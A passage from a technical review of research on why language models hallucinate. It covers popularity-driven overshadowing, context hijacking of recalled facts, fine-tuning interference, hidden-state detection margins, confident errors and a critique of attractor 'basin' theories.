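where α and P_c are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The formulas for length and size have the same form.

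The researchers used the formulas from the random sequences to predict error rates for models trained further on ordinary-language tasks. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, or four percentage points for an actual rate of 50%. This is good accuracy for formulas fitted to meaningless sequences. But the formulas can't hold indefinitely, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale eventually passes 100%, an error rate Llama-2-7B had already reached in the 2024 tests. They are also hard to apply outside experiments, since nobody can measure precisely how popular a fact is in real training text.

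The error becomes more frequent as models grow, which is surprising because larger models usually store more facts. A shortage of capacity therefore can't easily explain it. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise more strongly from popular patterns, at the expense of rare ones.

They also found individual cases in much larger models. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive, but its answer changed to 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead". DeepSeek-V3 wrongly attributed a paper on scaling laws to Kaplan, who wrote a different, better-known paper on the subject.

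*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in a larger comparison of Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned versions, 16% to 47% of hallucinations occurred even though the model gave substantial probability to the right answer, and this share rose steadily with model size. These cases are more consistent with another answer displacing the right one than with missing knowledge, but they don't show that the displacing answer was a more popular fact.

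### How a popular answer wins

One of the 2025 training sets shows how overshadowing could arise in a simple key-value memory. It contains five made-up events set in Dubai and one set in Istanbul, a company's move to a new headquarters. The questions about all six events share some wording.

Suppose a memory of the kind Nichani and colleagues studied stores each question as a key of length 1, with its city as the answer. Suppose also that the questions' shared wording gives any two keys a dot product of 0.8. The question about the headquarters has a dot product of 1 with its own key, so Istanbul scores 1. It also has a dot product of 0.8 with each of the five Dubai keys, so Dubai scores 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the memory returns "Dubai".

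Dubai wins whenever the dot product is above 0.2. With 100 Dubai events, it would win at anything above 0.01. A longer shared part also favors Dubai, because it makes the keys more alike. If every token counts equally, the dot product is 1 − 1/L, which is 0.8 for a relative length of 5. The example reproduces the direction of the popularity and length effects. It doesn't reproduce their gradual rise, because the memory only adds up its facts, whereas a real model adjusts its weights during training to reduce its errors.

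The answer "Dubai" is a displacement, since it is a complete stored answer with nothing of Istanbul in it. But just before a city is selected, the memory's output vector is a sum of four parts Dubai and one part Istanbul, which lies between the two stored answers even though nothing has settled there. Any memory of this kind produces an intermediate state when its keys overlap, so an intermediate hidden state is weak evidence for an attractor.

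The rare answer can still be recovered by subtracting the scores that come from the shared wording alone. When the words that describe the headquarters are hidden, the remaining shared wording gives Dubai a score of 4 and Istanbul 0.8. Subtracting these from the original scores leaves 0 for Dubai and 0.2 for Istanbul, so Istanbul ranks first.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar subtraction into a decoding method called CoDA, which compares the model's output probabilities with and without the suppressed words and favours tokens that depend on those words. On their questions about event dates, CoDA raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0%. The rare facts therefore often affected the model's output probabilities even when greedy decoding gave the popular answer. Zhang and colleagues worked only with output probabilities and left the model's internal representations to future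 work, so neither overshadowing paper tests the hidden-state half of the blend criterion.

### Tracing a false answer to the training text

Overshadowing explains errors by comparing two groups of facts. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) instead look for the words in a prompt that trigger a particular false answer. These words form a subsequence, meaning they keep their order but need not be next to each other.

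They measure the association between a subsequence s and an output o as

Ψ = log [p(o | s) / p(o)]

If a name appears in 1% of a model's answers overall but in 20% of its answers to prompts that contain the subsequence, Ψ is log 20, or about 3. Under the simplifying assumption that subsequences occur independently, the associations add up, so several weak cues can jointly favour an answer. The model gives a false answer when that answer's total is higher than the right answer's, and gives it with confidence when the total is much higher.

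In one example, OLMo-7B was given "El" and had to complete the name of a successful singer born in New York. Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model tended to produce Elton John, who was not born there. Elton John wrote songs for The Lion King, and adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made the model more likely to produce his name, although the sentence gives no information about the singer's identity.

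To find such triggers, Sun and colleagues generated 512 variations of each prompt by swapping tokens for similar ones, and searched for the subsequence most strongly associated with the false output. They then kept only that subsequence, which was half the length of the prompt, and filled the gaps in four ways, including with random tokens. On average, the same false output returned 46.5% of the time for Llama-70B and 42.5% for OLMo-7B, compared with 19.8% and 27.5% for the best existing methods for identifying influential words.

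When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise a machine-learning paper and gave it only a link, it described a different, famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". It gave the same answer even when only fragments of the link appeared among random words in several languages. The title and authors in its replies all belonged to the real Adam paper, so this was a displacement of one paper by another, not a combination like the patchwork citations.

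Because OLMo's training text is public, Sun and colleagues could check where its associations came from. They searched about 400 million documents and calculated how often a document with the trigger also contained the false output. This frequency correlated with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error (r = 0.72), so it accounts for about half of the variation in reliability (0.72² = 0.52). This is strong evidence that many false answers follow patterns in the training text.

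The method could provide the text-based half of a test for blends if researchers traced each part of a false answer separately and checked whether the parts lead to different documents. Sun and colleagues traced each false output as a whole, so their results show which words favour an answer but not whether the answer combines several facts.

### Changing a recalled fact with irrelevant context

Associations can also override a fact that the model recalls correctly in other contexts. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and it correctly answered "Paris". When they put the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before the prompt, it answered "Chicago". They call this context hijacking. LLaMA-7B gave the same wrong answer, but only after they repeated the sentence several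 times.

To test the effect more widely, they used CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 statements that each have a true and a false ending. They put "Do not think of" and the false ending before each prompt, up to five times. The model preferred the false ending on far more prompts after the first addition, and on still more with further repetitions.

Simple copying can't explain all of this, because adding a related word, such as "France" when the false ending was "French", could also shift the answer toward the false ending. Adding words from the true ending could instead improve recall.

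Jiang and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified single-layer transformer. Each token stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts, and the tokens in the context tend to share most of their concepts with the right answer. Attention averages the context tokens, and a matrix then acts as the memory. In the version they analysed mathematically, each candidate answer gets one vote from every context token that differs from it in exactly one concept.

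With three concepts, for example, the context tokens 001, 010 and 100 each differ from 000 in one place, so the answer 000 gets three votes. No other answer gets more than two. Adding 110, 101, 011 and a second 110, which each differ from 111 in one place, gives 111 four votes. Since 000 still has three, the memory switches from 000 to 111. If these tokens are added one at a time, the two answers tie before 111 takes over, and no intermediate answer ever leads.

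This constructed memory resembles the one that models learn in training. When Jiang and colleagues substituted it for the corresponding matrix in trained one-layer models, accuracy fell only slightly. But these models make a single pass, so they can't settle into a stable state over repeated updates, and a deep transformer may work differently.

The experiments also used small open models that are now old. Jiang and colleagues suspect that larger models have the same weakness but are harder to exploit. They cite an example from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the model was asked for the surname of a guitarist and singer called Elvis whose father was an actor. It answered "Presley", but Presley's father was not an actor, and the right answer was "Perkins".

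*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* gives a similar explanation for its "semantic illusions", in which associations make a false answer seem to fit the prompt.

### Interference between similar names

The closest parallel to crosstalk in a Hopfield network comes from training a language model on new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on other facts it could recall before this training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only facts the model could already recall.

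To find out why, they taught the model the countries of up to a million fictional places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million new places, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the codes reduced it by no more than 4. The model learned both sets completely, so the difference is hard to explain by a general lack of storage capacity or a general habit of answering unfamiliar questions.

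The damage also increased with similarity. For 10,000 new places, Kaplan and colleagues compared four kinds of name and measured how similar their hidden states were to those of real cities before training:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced with code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced with code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
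| Mixture of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Learning new facts can reduce a model's performance on other tasks more when their wording is more similar. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that learning new facts in one task reduced performance by 25.57% on tasks with the same wording, but by only 5.90% when about half of the tokens overlapped.

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with the key-value memory. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also raises Greece's score for every other place, in proportion to the overlap between that place's key and Bergadena's. Milan's key overlaps a lot, so Greece's score for Milan rises. One update has little effect, but many can add up until a wrong country scores higher than Italy. According to their formula, the risk depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their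 average squared overlap with the old fact.

The formula fits the order of the four kinds of name, but the measured similarities can't simply be used as the overlaps. A million random codes with a similarity of 0.45 would have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000, while the total for 10,000 realistic names can't exceed 10,000. By that measure the codes should have done more damage than the names, but they did less. Perhaps much of the measured similarity comes from features that all inputs share and that don't affect recall. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative.

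The experiment shows that similar facts interfere with each other, which is one part of blending. At layer 14, the hidden states for real places moved by about 11% (measured as 1 minus cosine similarity) during training on realistic names, but by only 5% during training on codes. But this doesn't show whether the states moved towards the new places. The formula also describes competition between complete answers, such as Milan being in Italy or in Greece, rather than a blend of them.

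Two ways of training largely preserved the model's old facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model kept its old facts but learned almost none of the new ones, which supports the idea that feed-forward layers store much of this knowledge. When they instead penalised changes in the model's output probabilities, it learned the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

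### What the hidden states look like

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined hidden states during errors that come from strong associations. They gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The model completed 3,506 correctly. For each error, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed the error as associated with the subject if this change was larger than the average for correct answers.

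By this test, 1,406 errors, or 16%, were associated. Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. In the group with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, they made up 14% of all answers and about 29% of the errors. The remaining errors depended little on the subject. Most of them concerned obscure subjects, about which the model may have stored nothing.

The associated errors looked like correct recall inside the model. Information flowed from the subject's name to the last token about as strongly in both cases, and the hidden states of the two groups largely overlapped. A classifier trained on the last token's hidden state distinguished associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the other errors. The probability of the answer did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect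 whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

These results fit displacement, in which the model recalls a real association that answers a different question. They also provide a rough test for blending. At layer 25, the hidden states of two correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, as did those of two associated errors. If each error were halfway between two unrelated facts, averaging would cancel some of what makes each fact distinct and raise the similarity between errors to about 0.33. The measurements therefore show no sign of widespread blending between unrelated facts. They can't rule out blends of closely related facts, such as two facts about Obama, because averaging those would barely change the similarity.

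A direct test would compare individual cases. If a model falsely answers that Obama was born in Chicago, researchers could record the hidden states for his real birthplace and for true statements about Obama and Chicago, then check whether the state that produced the error lies between them. Cheang and colleagues instead compared whole groups of answers. They also corrupted hidden states at different layers, but measured only how much the output changed. That shows where the model holds the information it needs, but not whether a disturbed state returns to its original position.

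## What does a model do when the fact was never stored?

A model that lacks a fact sometimes says so and sometimes invents one, and the wording of the question can determine which it does. *PhantomBench* measures this with more than 60,000 plausible names and terms made by recombining parts of real ones, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". It excludes any combination that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Six widely used open models failed to abstain 16% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Gemma 3 12B answered 73% of all the questions, while Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7%.

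Llama's caution may be partly indiscriminate, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

Larger models are not reliably better at this. Llama 3 70B made up meanings for 51% of the nonexistent terms, compared with 26% for the 8B version. In the coding tests of *Refusing the Impossible*, hallucination on theoretically impossible tasks fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest, but size hardly helped with plausible names of software that nobody had published. A model can work out from general principles that a task is impossible, but it has to know which names exist to recognize a well-formed fake.

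### When invented answers begin

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, looked for when in training a model starts to invent facts. They trained a small, 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of 64,000 made-up people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They also tested the model on 16,000 people it had never seen.

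The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then plateaued while its attention layers learned to pass on information about the person's name. It learned which person had which attributes only after this plateau. Restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau eliminated it.

A model that knows nothing about a person should spread its probability over all the possible answers. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so with 200 equally common universities its average loss would be ln 200, or about 5.3. If it instead put 90% on one arbitrary university and shared the rest equally among the others, its average loss would be about 7.6. A loss above the level expected from ignorance alone therefore indicates unjustified confidence.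 For people the model had never seen, the loss rose above that level shortly after the plateau.

Real recall and confident invention therefore appeared at about the same time. A key-value memory would behave like this, because it returns an answer for any key, including a stranger's name. The model was less confident about strangers than about people in its training data, however. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this difference might shrink if the same network had to store more people, because their keys would be closer together, but they did not test this.

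When the model was later trained on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Further training on rarely seen people from the original set did no such damage, and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. The researchers reproduced the main pattern in a network with one hidden layer and no attention. That network processes its input in a single pass, so the damage doesn't require a state that settles into an attractor.

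### Teaching a model 1,600 codes

Liang and colleagues offer an attractor explanation of missing facts. They taught Qwen2.5-3B about 1,600 invented entities, named E000000 to E001599, each with a random five-digit code. The model could not infer a code from anything else it had learned, so it had to read the code in the prompt or recall it from its weights.

They left the model's original weights unchanged and trained small add-ons called LoRA adapters. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, which limits how much the adapter can change that matrix. They placed adapters in the part of attention that selects tokens (query-key), the part that takes information from them (value), the feed-forward networks, or all three.

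They also trained the model in two ways. Narrow training used a single wording of the question, repeated 100 times for each entity. Varied training used 53 wordings, along with synonyms and irrelevant opening sentences. After narrow training, every version recalled the codes perfectly in the original wording but failed completely when the researchers rearranged the question or gave only the entity's name. Varied training produced more flexible recall, but sometimes at a high price:

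| Adapter | Narrow training: reads a code in the prompt | Varied training: reads a code in the prompt | Varied training: recalls a stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 99.5% | 95% | 12% |
| Value | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| All three | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Without an adapter, the model read codes in the prompt correctly more than 99% of the time. The results support the view that feed-forward networks are the main store of facts. They also show that strengthening this store can stop a model from using information in its prompt, a failure Liang and colleagues call context deafness.

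### Competing basins

Liang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. The first is a conflict between a code given in the prompt and a different code stored in the weights. They describe the stored code as a lasting basin and the prompt as a temporary pull away from it. In the second, the model never learned about the entity, so there is no basin.

After narrow training, the model never gave the stored code when the prompt contained a different one. The query-key version nearly always copied the code in the prompt, but the version with all three adapters did so only 40.5% of the time and otherwise gave neither code. For example, when the prompt's code was 98255, it wrote "9825 Fourth Ward is", apparently treating the first four digits as part of a street address.

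After varied training, the first digit matched the stored code about 77% of the time, but accuracy fell almost to chance by the fifth. Output entropy stayed flat throughout, so it did not signal the drop. Liang and colleagues attribute the decline to interference that builds up with every digit. With an attractor in the growing text, a correct start should instead make the rest of the code easier to recover.

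If the prompt and the weights exert competing pulls, accuracy should rise or at least stay the same when they agree, because both then pull toward the same code. With narrow training, accuracy rose from 39% to 63% for the feed-forward version and hardly changed for the query-key version. But it fell from 92% to 53% for the value version and from 30% to 20% for the version with all three adapters. Each agreement test had only 30 trials, but the drop from 92% to 53% is hard to attribute to chance.

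### A missing basin

Without an adapter, the model declined to give codes for entities it had never learned. With any of the adapters, it answered with five digits. The feed-forward version gave 95991 for both E002003 and E002004.

According to Liang and colleagues, the hidden state has no basin to enter and drifts, while the output layer, which turns hidden states into token probabilities, still produces a confident answer. A simpler possibility is that training taught the model to answer every question of this form with a code. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a 2024 analysis that supports this. The analysis found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they learned for training questions that were also unfamiliar.

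Refusals in the training data would help separate these explanations, but the paper is inconsistent about whether there were any. Its main text says there were none, while an appendix says the varied training set included 1,000 refusals for unknown entities.

The invented names also limit what the experiment can show about ordinary names. Kaplan and colleagues found that realistic place names interfered with a model's existing knowledge far more than random identifiers did. E002003 resembles the other entities in the experiment but little else the model knows, while "Borgovia" resembles many real places, so the model has many more facts to draw on when it answers.

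### Are the invented codes blends?

Because Liang and colleagues knew every stored code, they could check what the invented ones were made of. They report four figures that seem to disagree about how often an unknown entity leads the model to a stored one:

| Result for unknown entities | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Answers matched stored codes 17 to 21 times as often as chance | The finished text |
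| About 16% of the matches belonged to the nearest stored entity | Whether the text agrees with the hidden state |
| 31 of 60 paths ended in some stored entity's basin | Hidden states while the model writes the digits |
| 9 of 100 states showed early signs of capture | The hidden state before the first digit |

Between 30% and 37% of the invented answers were codes that belonged to other entities. A random guess would match a stored code about 1.8% of the time, since there were 1,586 different stored codes among 90,000 possible ones, so the observed rate was 17 to 21 times chance. These errors are displacements because the whole answer comes from one stored item. The displacement rate depended heavily on the adapter. After narrow training, it was 4% for the query-key version and 31% for the version with all three adapters, and it reached 80.5% with larger adapters.

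The other answers matched no stored code. They could be blends of stored codes, but their digits aren't enough to distinguish blends from random numbers. About 83% of all possible three-digit openings appear among the stored codes, as does almost certainly every possible two-digit ending, so most random numbers could be assembled from the start of one stored code and the end of another.

The hidden states are more informative. After varied training, the hidden state for a known entity averaged 22 units from that entity's computed centre and about 133 from the next nearest centre. An even blend of two neighbouring entities should be about 65 from each of their centres. The states for unknown entities averaged 133 from the nearest centre, about twice as far. This is evidence that they are not blends of neighbouring entities, although a blend of two very different entities could be that far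 from the nearest centre.

The nine states with early signs of capture were at a distance of about 120, compared with 134 for the other 91. Liang and colleagues attribute this to similar names. For example, the question about E002050 moved the state slightly towards E001050. But 120 is much further than the distance of 22 for a known entity, so these states had at most started to approach a basin.

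Capture can become more common later because each digit the model writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written "959", its hidden states will resemble those for stored codes that start with 959. On average, fewer than two stored codes start with any given three digits, so a model that had learned the codes as digit sequences could complete one without recalling the entity it belonged to. This could explain both the captured paths and the matching answers. The captured paths had lower output entropy (0.16, versus 0.44 for the others), so the model was more confident when it ended up near a stored code.

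Liang and colleagues mostly blame the output layer, because about 84% of the matching codes did not belong to the nearest stored entity. They argue that the layer defaults to codes from training wherever the hidden state is. But they never trained the output layer, and it had produced refusals before they added the adapters. The adapters must therefore have moved the hidden states into regions that this layer converts into stored codes.

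The remaining 16% is far more than chance would produce. If the answer were unrelated to the nearest entity, its code would match only about once in 1,600 cases. Some unknown entities therefore retrieved a neighbour's code, but this accounts for only about 5% of all invented answers.

### Distance from known facts as a warning

Liang and colleagues used these distances to detect invented answers. For each stored entity i they computed a centre m_i, the average of the final-layer hidden states for several wordings of the question. The margin of a new question x is the distance from its hidden state h(x) to the nearest centre:

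margin(x) = the smallest value of |h(x) − m_i| over all stored entities

They measured it just before the model wrote the first digit. A small margin suggests that the model knows the answer. The averages for 450 questions, after varied training, were:

| Question | Correct answers | Output entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known entity, training wording | 100% | 0.00 | 22 |
| Known entity, new wording | 100% | 0.00 | 35 |
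| Known entity, different code in prompt | 32% | 0.11 | 102 |
| Unknown entity | 0% | 0.38 | 133 |
| Unknown entity, code in prompt | 0% | 0.49 | 150 |

The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.993 for the margin and 0.968 for output entropy. This small difference matters for a system that has to catch every invented answer. About 13% of the answers about unknown entities had almost no entropy, as correct recall does. An entropy threshold low enough to catch them all would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers about known entities. A margin threshold rejected none of those correct answers, because the margin was below 32 for every known entity and above 104 for every unknown one.

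The margin was less useful for conflicts, where its AUROC was below 0.75. Liang and colleagues had expected this, because the entity in a conflict does have a basin. In 96% of conflicts, the nearest centre was the entity's own, even when the answer was wrong.

Narrow training is a bigger problem for the idea that a stored fact is a basin around a centre. With 1,600 entities, the feed-forward version recalled every code in the training wording, but its margin had an AUROC of only 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. With 50 entities, the AUROC had been 0.99. A model can therefore recall facts perfectly without having hidden states that separate known entities from unknown ones by distance.

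Liang and colleagues tested recall by adding noise to each number in the input vector. After varied training, recall survived noise of 0.5% of the vector's length per number but was almost completely lost at 2%. At 1%, about 6% of answers were wrong, compared with 91% after narrow training. Output entropy rose with the errors, so the model became less certain when noise disrupted its recall of a known code, whereas it could remain fully confident about an unknown entity.

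### A perfect score on ordinary facts

These results come from codes that Liang and colleagues added to the model. To check whether the margin also works for facts from the original training, they asked the unmodified model 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly. The margin separated these from the 47 wrong answers with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for output entropy.

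The perfect score is much weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers computed the centres from three wordings of each correctly answered question, then measured how close those same questions were to the centres. They computed no centres from the wrongly answered questions. A correctly answered question would therefore tend to be near a centre even if hidden states contained no information about what the model knows.

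If every wording of every question had a random vector of length 1, the average of three such vectors would be about 0.82 from each of the three and about 1.15 from any other vector. With 2,048 dimensions these distances hardly vary, so this effect alone would give an AUROC of 1.000 if each test used one of the averaged wordings. The AUROC would be the same if someone picked 149 questions at random and called them "known". In the actual experiment, the average distances were 44.7 and 87.5.

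A fairer test uses centres from one group of questions to judge another. With centres from capitals only, the AUROC was 0.528 for continents, close to guessing, and 0.171 for languages, so wrong answers about languages were usually closer to the centres than right ones. The AUROC for the two groups combined was 0.849. Since it was low for each group alone, the high combined figure must come largely from comparing questions about languages with questions about continents.

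Other results suggest that hidden states carry some information about correctness. A linear classifier trained on the hidden states from some of the 196 questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on the rest. A small network trained on questions about capitals to estimate the margin reached 0.887 on languages and continents combined. It scored 1.000 on languages, but so did output entropy, and it scored only 0.620 on continents. A general signal that a name is familiar, like the one from the name-recognising circuits other researchers have described, could also transfer between subjects without any basins.

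The margin had the same difficulty with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. The model answered only 59 correctly. Centres from those 59 gave an AUROC of 0.858, but this score has the same problem as the perfect score. Centres from capitals gave 0.476. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that centres don't transfer to such questions, and suggest that a widespread misconception may have its own well-formed basin.

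### Confident errors and model size

Liang and colleagues also propose a law for how often wrong answers are confident:

C = exp(−c/gap)

C is the share of wrong answers with an output entropy below 0.1. The gap is the difference between the model's two highest token scores before softmax, averaged over its wrong answers. The constant c depends on the entropy threshold.

The law follows from two observations. Entropy falls below 0.1 when the gap exceeds about 5, where the top token is about 150 times as likely as the second. The gaps on wrong answers roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share above any value x is about exp(−x/average gap). Setting x to about 5, the gap at the entropy cutoff, gives the law.

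For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, the average gap was 3.01 and the model's own cutoff was 4.75. The law therefore predicts that exp(−4.75/3.01), or about 21%, of its wrong answers are confident, and the measured share was about 20%. For the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the predicted share was 0.17% and the measured share was 0.3%.

The law accounted for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of C across 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The 12 models came from four families and had 0.36 billion to 14 billion parameters. The fit is good, but it is little evidence for or against attractors, because entropy and the gap both measure how sharply a model favours its top token. Models with a larger average gap should therefore have more low-entropy errors whatever the cause.

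The link to model size is weaker. Liang and colleagues argue that the gap grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. They base this on *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), which derives a one-third power law for training time, so eight times as much training would double the scale of the scores. That result applies to an intermediate stage of training, and some runs with low learning rates did not clearly show it. Applying it to model size also requires assuming that larger models train for proportionally longer.

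Within the Qwen family, the gap grew roughly as predicted. But among models of about 7 billion parameters, the share of TriviaQA errors made with confidence varied widely, from 2.5% for Falcon3 to 7.1% for Qwen2.5 and 20.2% for Mistral. In a controlled test with small artificial networks, increasing the width from 16 to 256 raised this share from 52% to 99%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 55%, whereas larger language models are usually more accurate.

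Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could explain some of these differences. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), models without post-training made errors with low confidence, while post-training pushed thousands of errors above 95% confidence. In 68.4% of the confident errors the paper examined, repeated sampling produced the same invented name. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers, separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training but only 0.51 after it. All 12 models behind the proposed law had undergone post-training, so the data can't separate its effect from that of size.

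The wrong answers the law is based on may also include some about facts the models knew. *HACK* (2025) examined only errors on questions whose answers the model knew and found that the model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of them, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A confident error therefore doesn't show that the fact was missing. Yeom and colleagues suggest that the same tendency to concentrate probability on one answer produces both confident right answers and confident wrong ones.

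## Do hallucinating models collapse to a default internal state?

Researchers have not shown that hallucinating models collapse to a default internal state. The idea is that a model with nothing to recall falls back on a default hidden state that depends little on the question, and generates fluent text from there. Cherukuri and Varshney developed this idea furthest in their April 2026 paper on hallucination basins. They found differences between the hidden states of true and false answers, but their experiments did not test for a default state, and many of the results don't fit their theory.

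### The reference state

Cherukuri and Varshney's theory starts with 1,000 prompts that contain almost no information, such as an empty string, "The" or "Hello". At each layer, they average the hidden states from these prompts to get a reference state, μ. They define a hallucination basin as the set of all hidden states within a distance r of μ.

A true basin also requires that hidden states entering the ball stay inside it at later layers, and that all states inside it lead to the same output probabilities, whatever the prompt. A model in such a basin would answer a question about the Treaty of Borgovia much as it would answer any other question that led it into the basin.

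Contraction is supposed to keep the states inside. A layer f contracts towards the reference state if

|f(h) − μ′| ≤ α|h − μ|, with α below 1

where μ′ is the reference state at the next layer. The trapping theorem applies to a block of layers that all contract in this way. If a hidden state is inside the ball at the start of the block, its distance from the reference state after k layers is at most αᵏ × r.

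For example, let α be 0.8 and r be 10, and suppose two prompts put the hidden state on opposite sides of the ball, 20 apart. After ten layers, each state is at most 1.07 from the centre, so the two are at most about 2.1 apart. This leaves the output layer with much less information for distinguishing the prompts.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes most of its conclusion. If every layer pulls states towards the centre, the states obviously end up near it. Whether real layers do this has to be measured, and Cherukuri and Varshney do not report α for any layer. They accept that layers can't contract everywhere, because that would destroy the information in every prompt.

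Contraction can also be reversed. If the next ten layers each stretched distances by a factor of 1.25, the two states would be 20 apart again, with nothing lost.

A further theorem concerns the second property, that trapped states produce an output insensitive to the prompt. It bounds how much the output can change when the hidden state moves slightly. But this bound comes from the smoothness of the output layer, so it applies equally to states outside the ball.

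### Predictions for different tasks

Cherukuri and Varshney expect the geometry to depend on how many valid answers a task has. If a question has one right answer and the model lacks it, the hidden state should fall to the reference state, so false answers should be tightly packed and easy to separate from true ones. Because a summary can be right in many ways, true and false summaries should both spread out and overlap. A model recalls a common misconception from its training text much as it recalls a fact, so false answers of this kind should form several basins that are hard to distinguish from true recall.

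They express this as a variance ratio, which is the variance of the hidden states for true answers divided by the variance for false ones. A high ratio means that false answers are packed more tightly. Their theorem gives a lower limit:

variance ratio ≥ C × log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of valid answers and C is a constant that depends on the model. The limit rises with n, while the measured ratio falls:

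| Task | Valid answers, n | log₂(n + 1) | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one answer | 1 | 1 | 1.82 to 10.00 |
| Common misconceptions | 2 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.6 | 1.16 to 1.39 |
| Summaries | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.01 to 1.45 |

A small enough C would avoid an outright contradiction for any finite number of summaries. With a million valid summaries, C would have to be below about 0.07 to allow a ratio of 1.45. But the limit for single-answer questions would then also be about 0.07, which doesn't explain why their ratio reaches 10.

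The verbal argument matches the measurements because it includes the claim that false answers to single-answer questions are tightly packed. The proof accounts for this packing in C, which includes the number of dimensions over which false answers spread. That number would have to change from task to task, so C can't be a constant of the model.

### The separation tests

Cherukuri and Varshney ran their main experiments on four small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). They computed one centre for true answers and one for hallucinated answers, using the final token's hidden state in 70% of the examples. They then scored each remaining example by comparing its distances from the two centres. The results below are AUROCs at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also ran two larger models on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets.

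| Dataset | Task | Four small models | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Questions that take several steps | 0.91 to 1.00 | – | – |
| HaluEval QA | Questions with short answers | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.571 | 0.704 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.61 to 0.77 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| FEVER | Checking a claim | 0.52 to 0.73 | – | – |
| HaluEval summarisation | Summaries | 0.51 to 0.68 | – | – |

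Results from the small models partly support the prediction. Separation is best on MuSiQue and HaluEval QA, and among the worst on summaries. But FEVER doesn't fit, because Cherukuri and Varshney class fact-checking as a single-answer task, yet all four models scored lower on it than on TruthfulQA.

The larger models reverse the pattern. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were close to chance on HaluEval QA (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.73) and nearly perfect on TruthfulQA (0.90 to 0.98). Mistral-7B shows the same reversal. The paper nevertheless describes TruthfulQA as near random across all models and explains why misconceptions should be inseparable.

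Cherukuri and Varshney's 0.944 is hard to interpret. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, including classifiers trained on hidden states. The three best classifiers of this kind scored only 0.63 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA with an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Either the 0.944 depends on how Cherukuri and Varshney set up that run, or the two versions of the model differ a great deal.

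### Two different centres

In the theory, the centre of the basin is the average state for uninformative prompts, but the experiments use the average state for hallucinated answers. The results do not show that these two points are close together. Even a perfect AUROC would therefore not show that false answers approach a default state, because any two groups of answers that differ in some way will have different centres.

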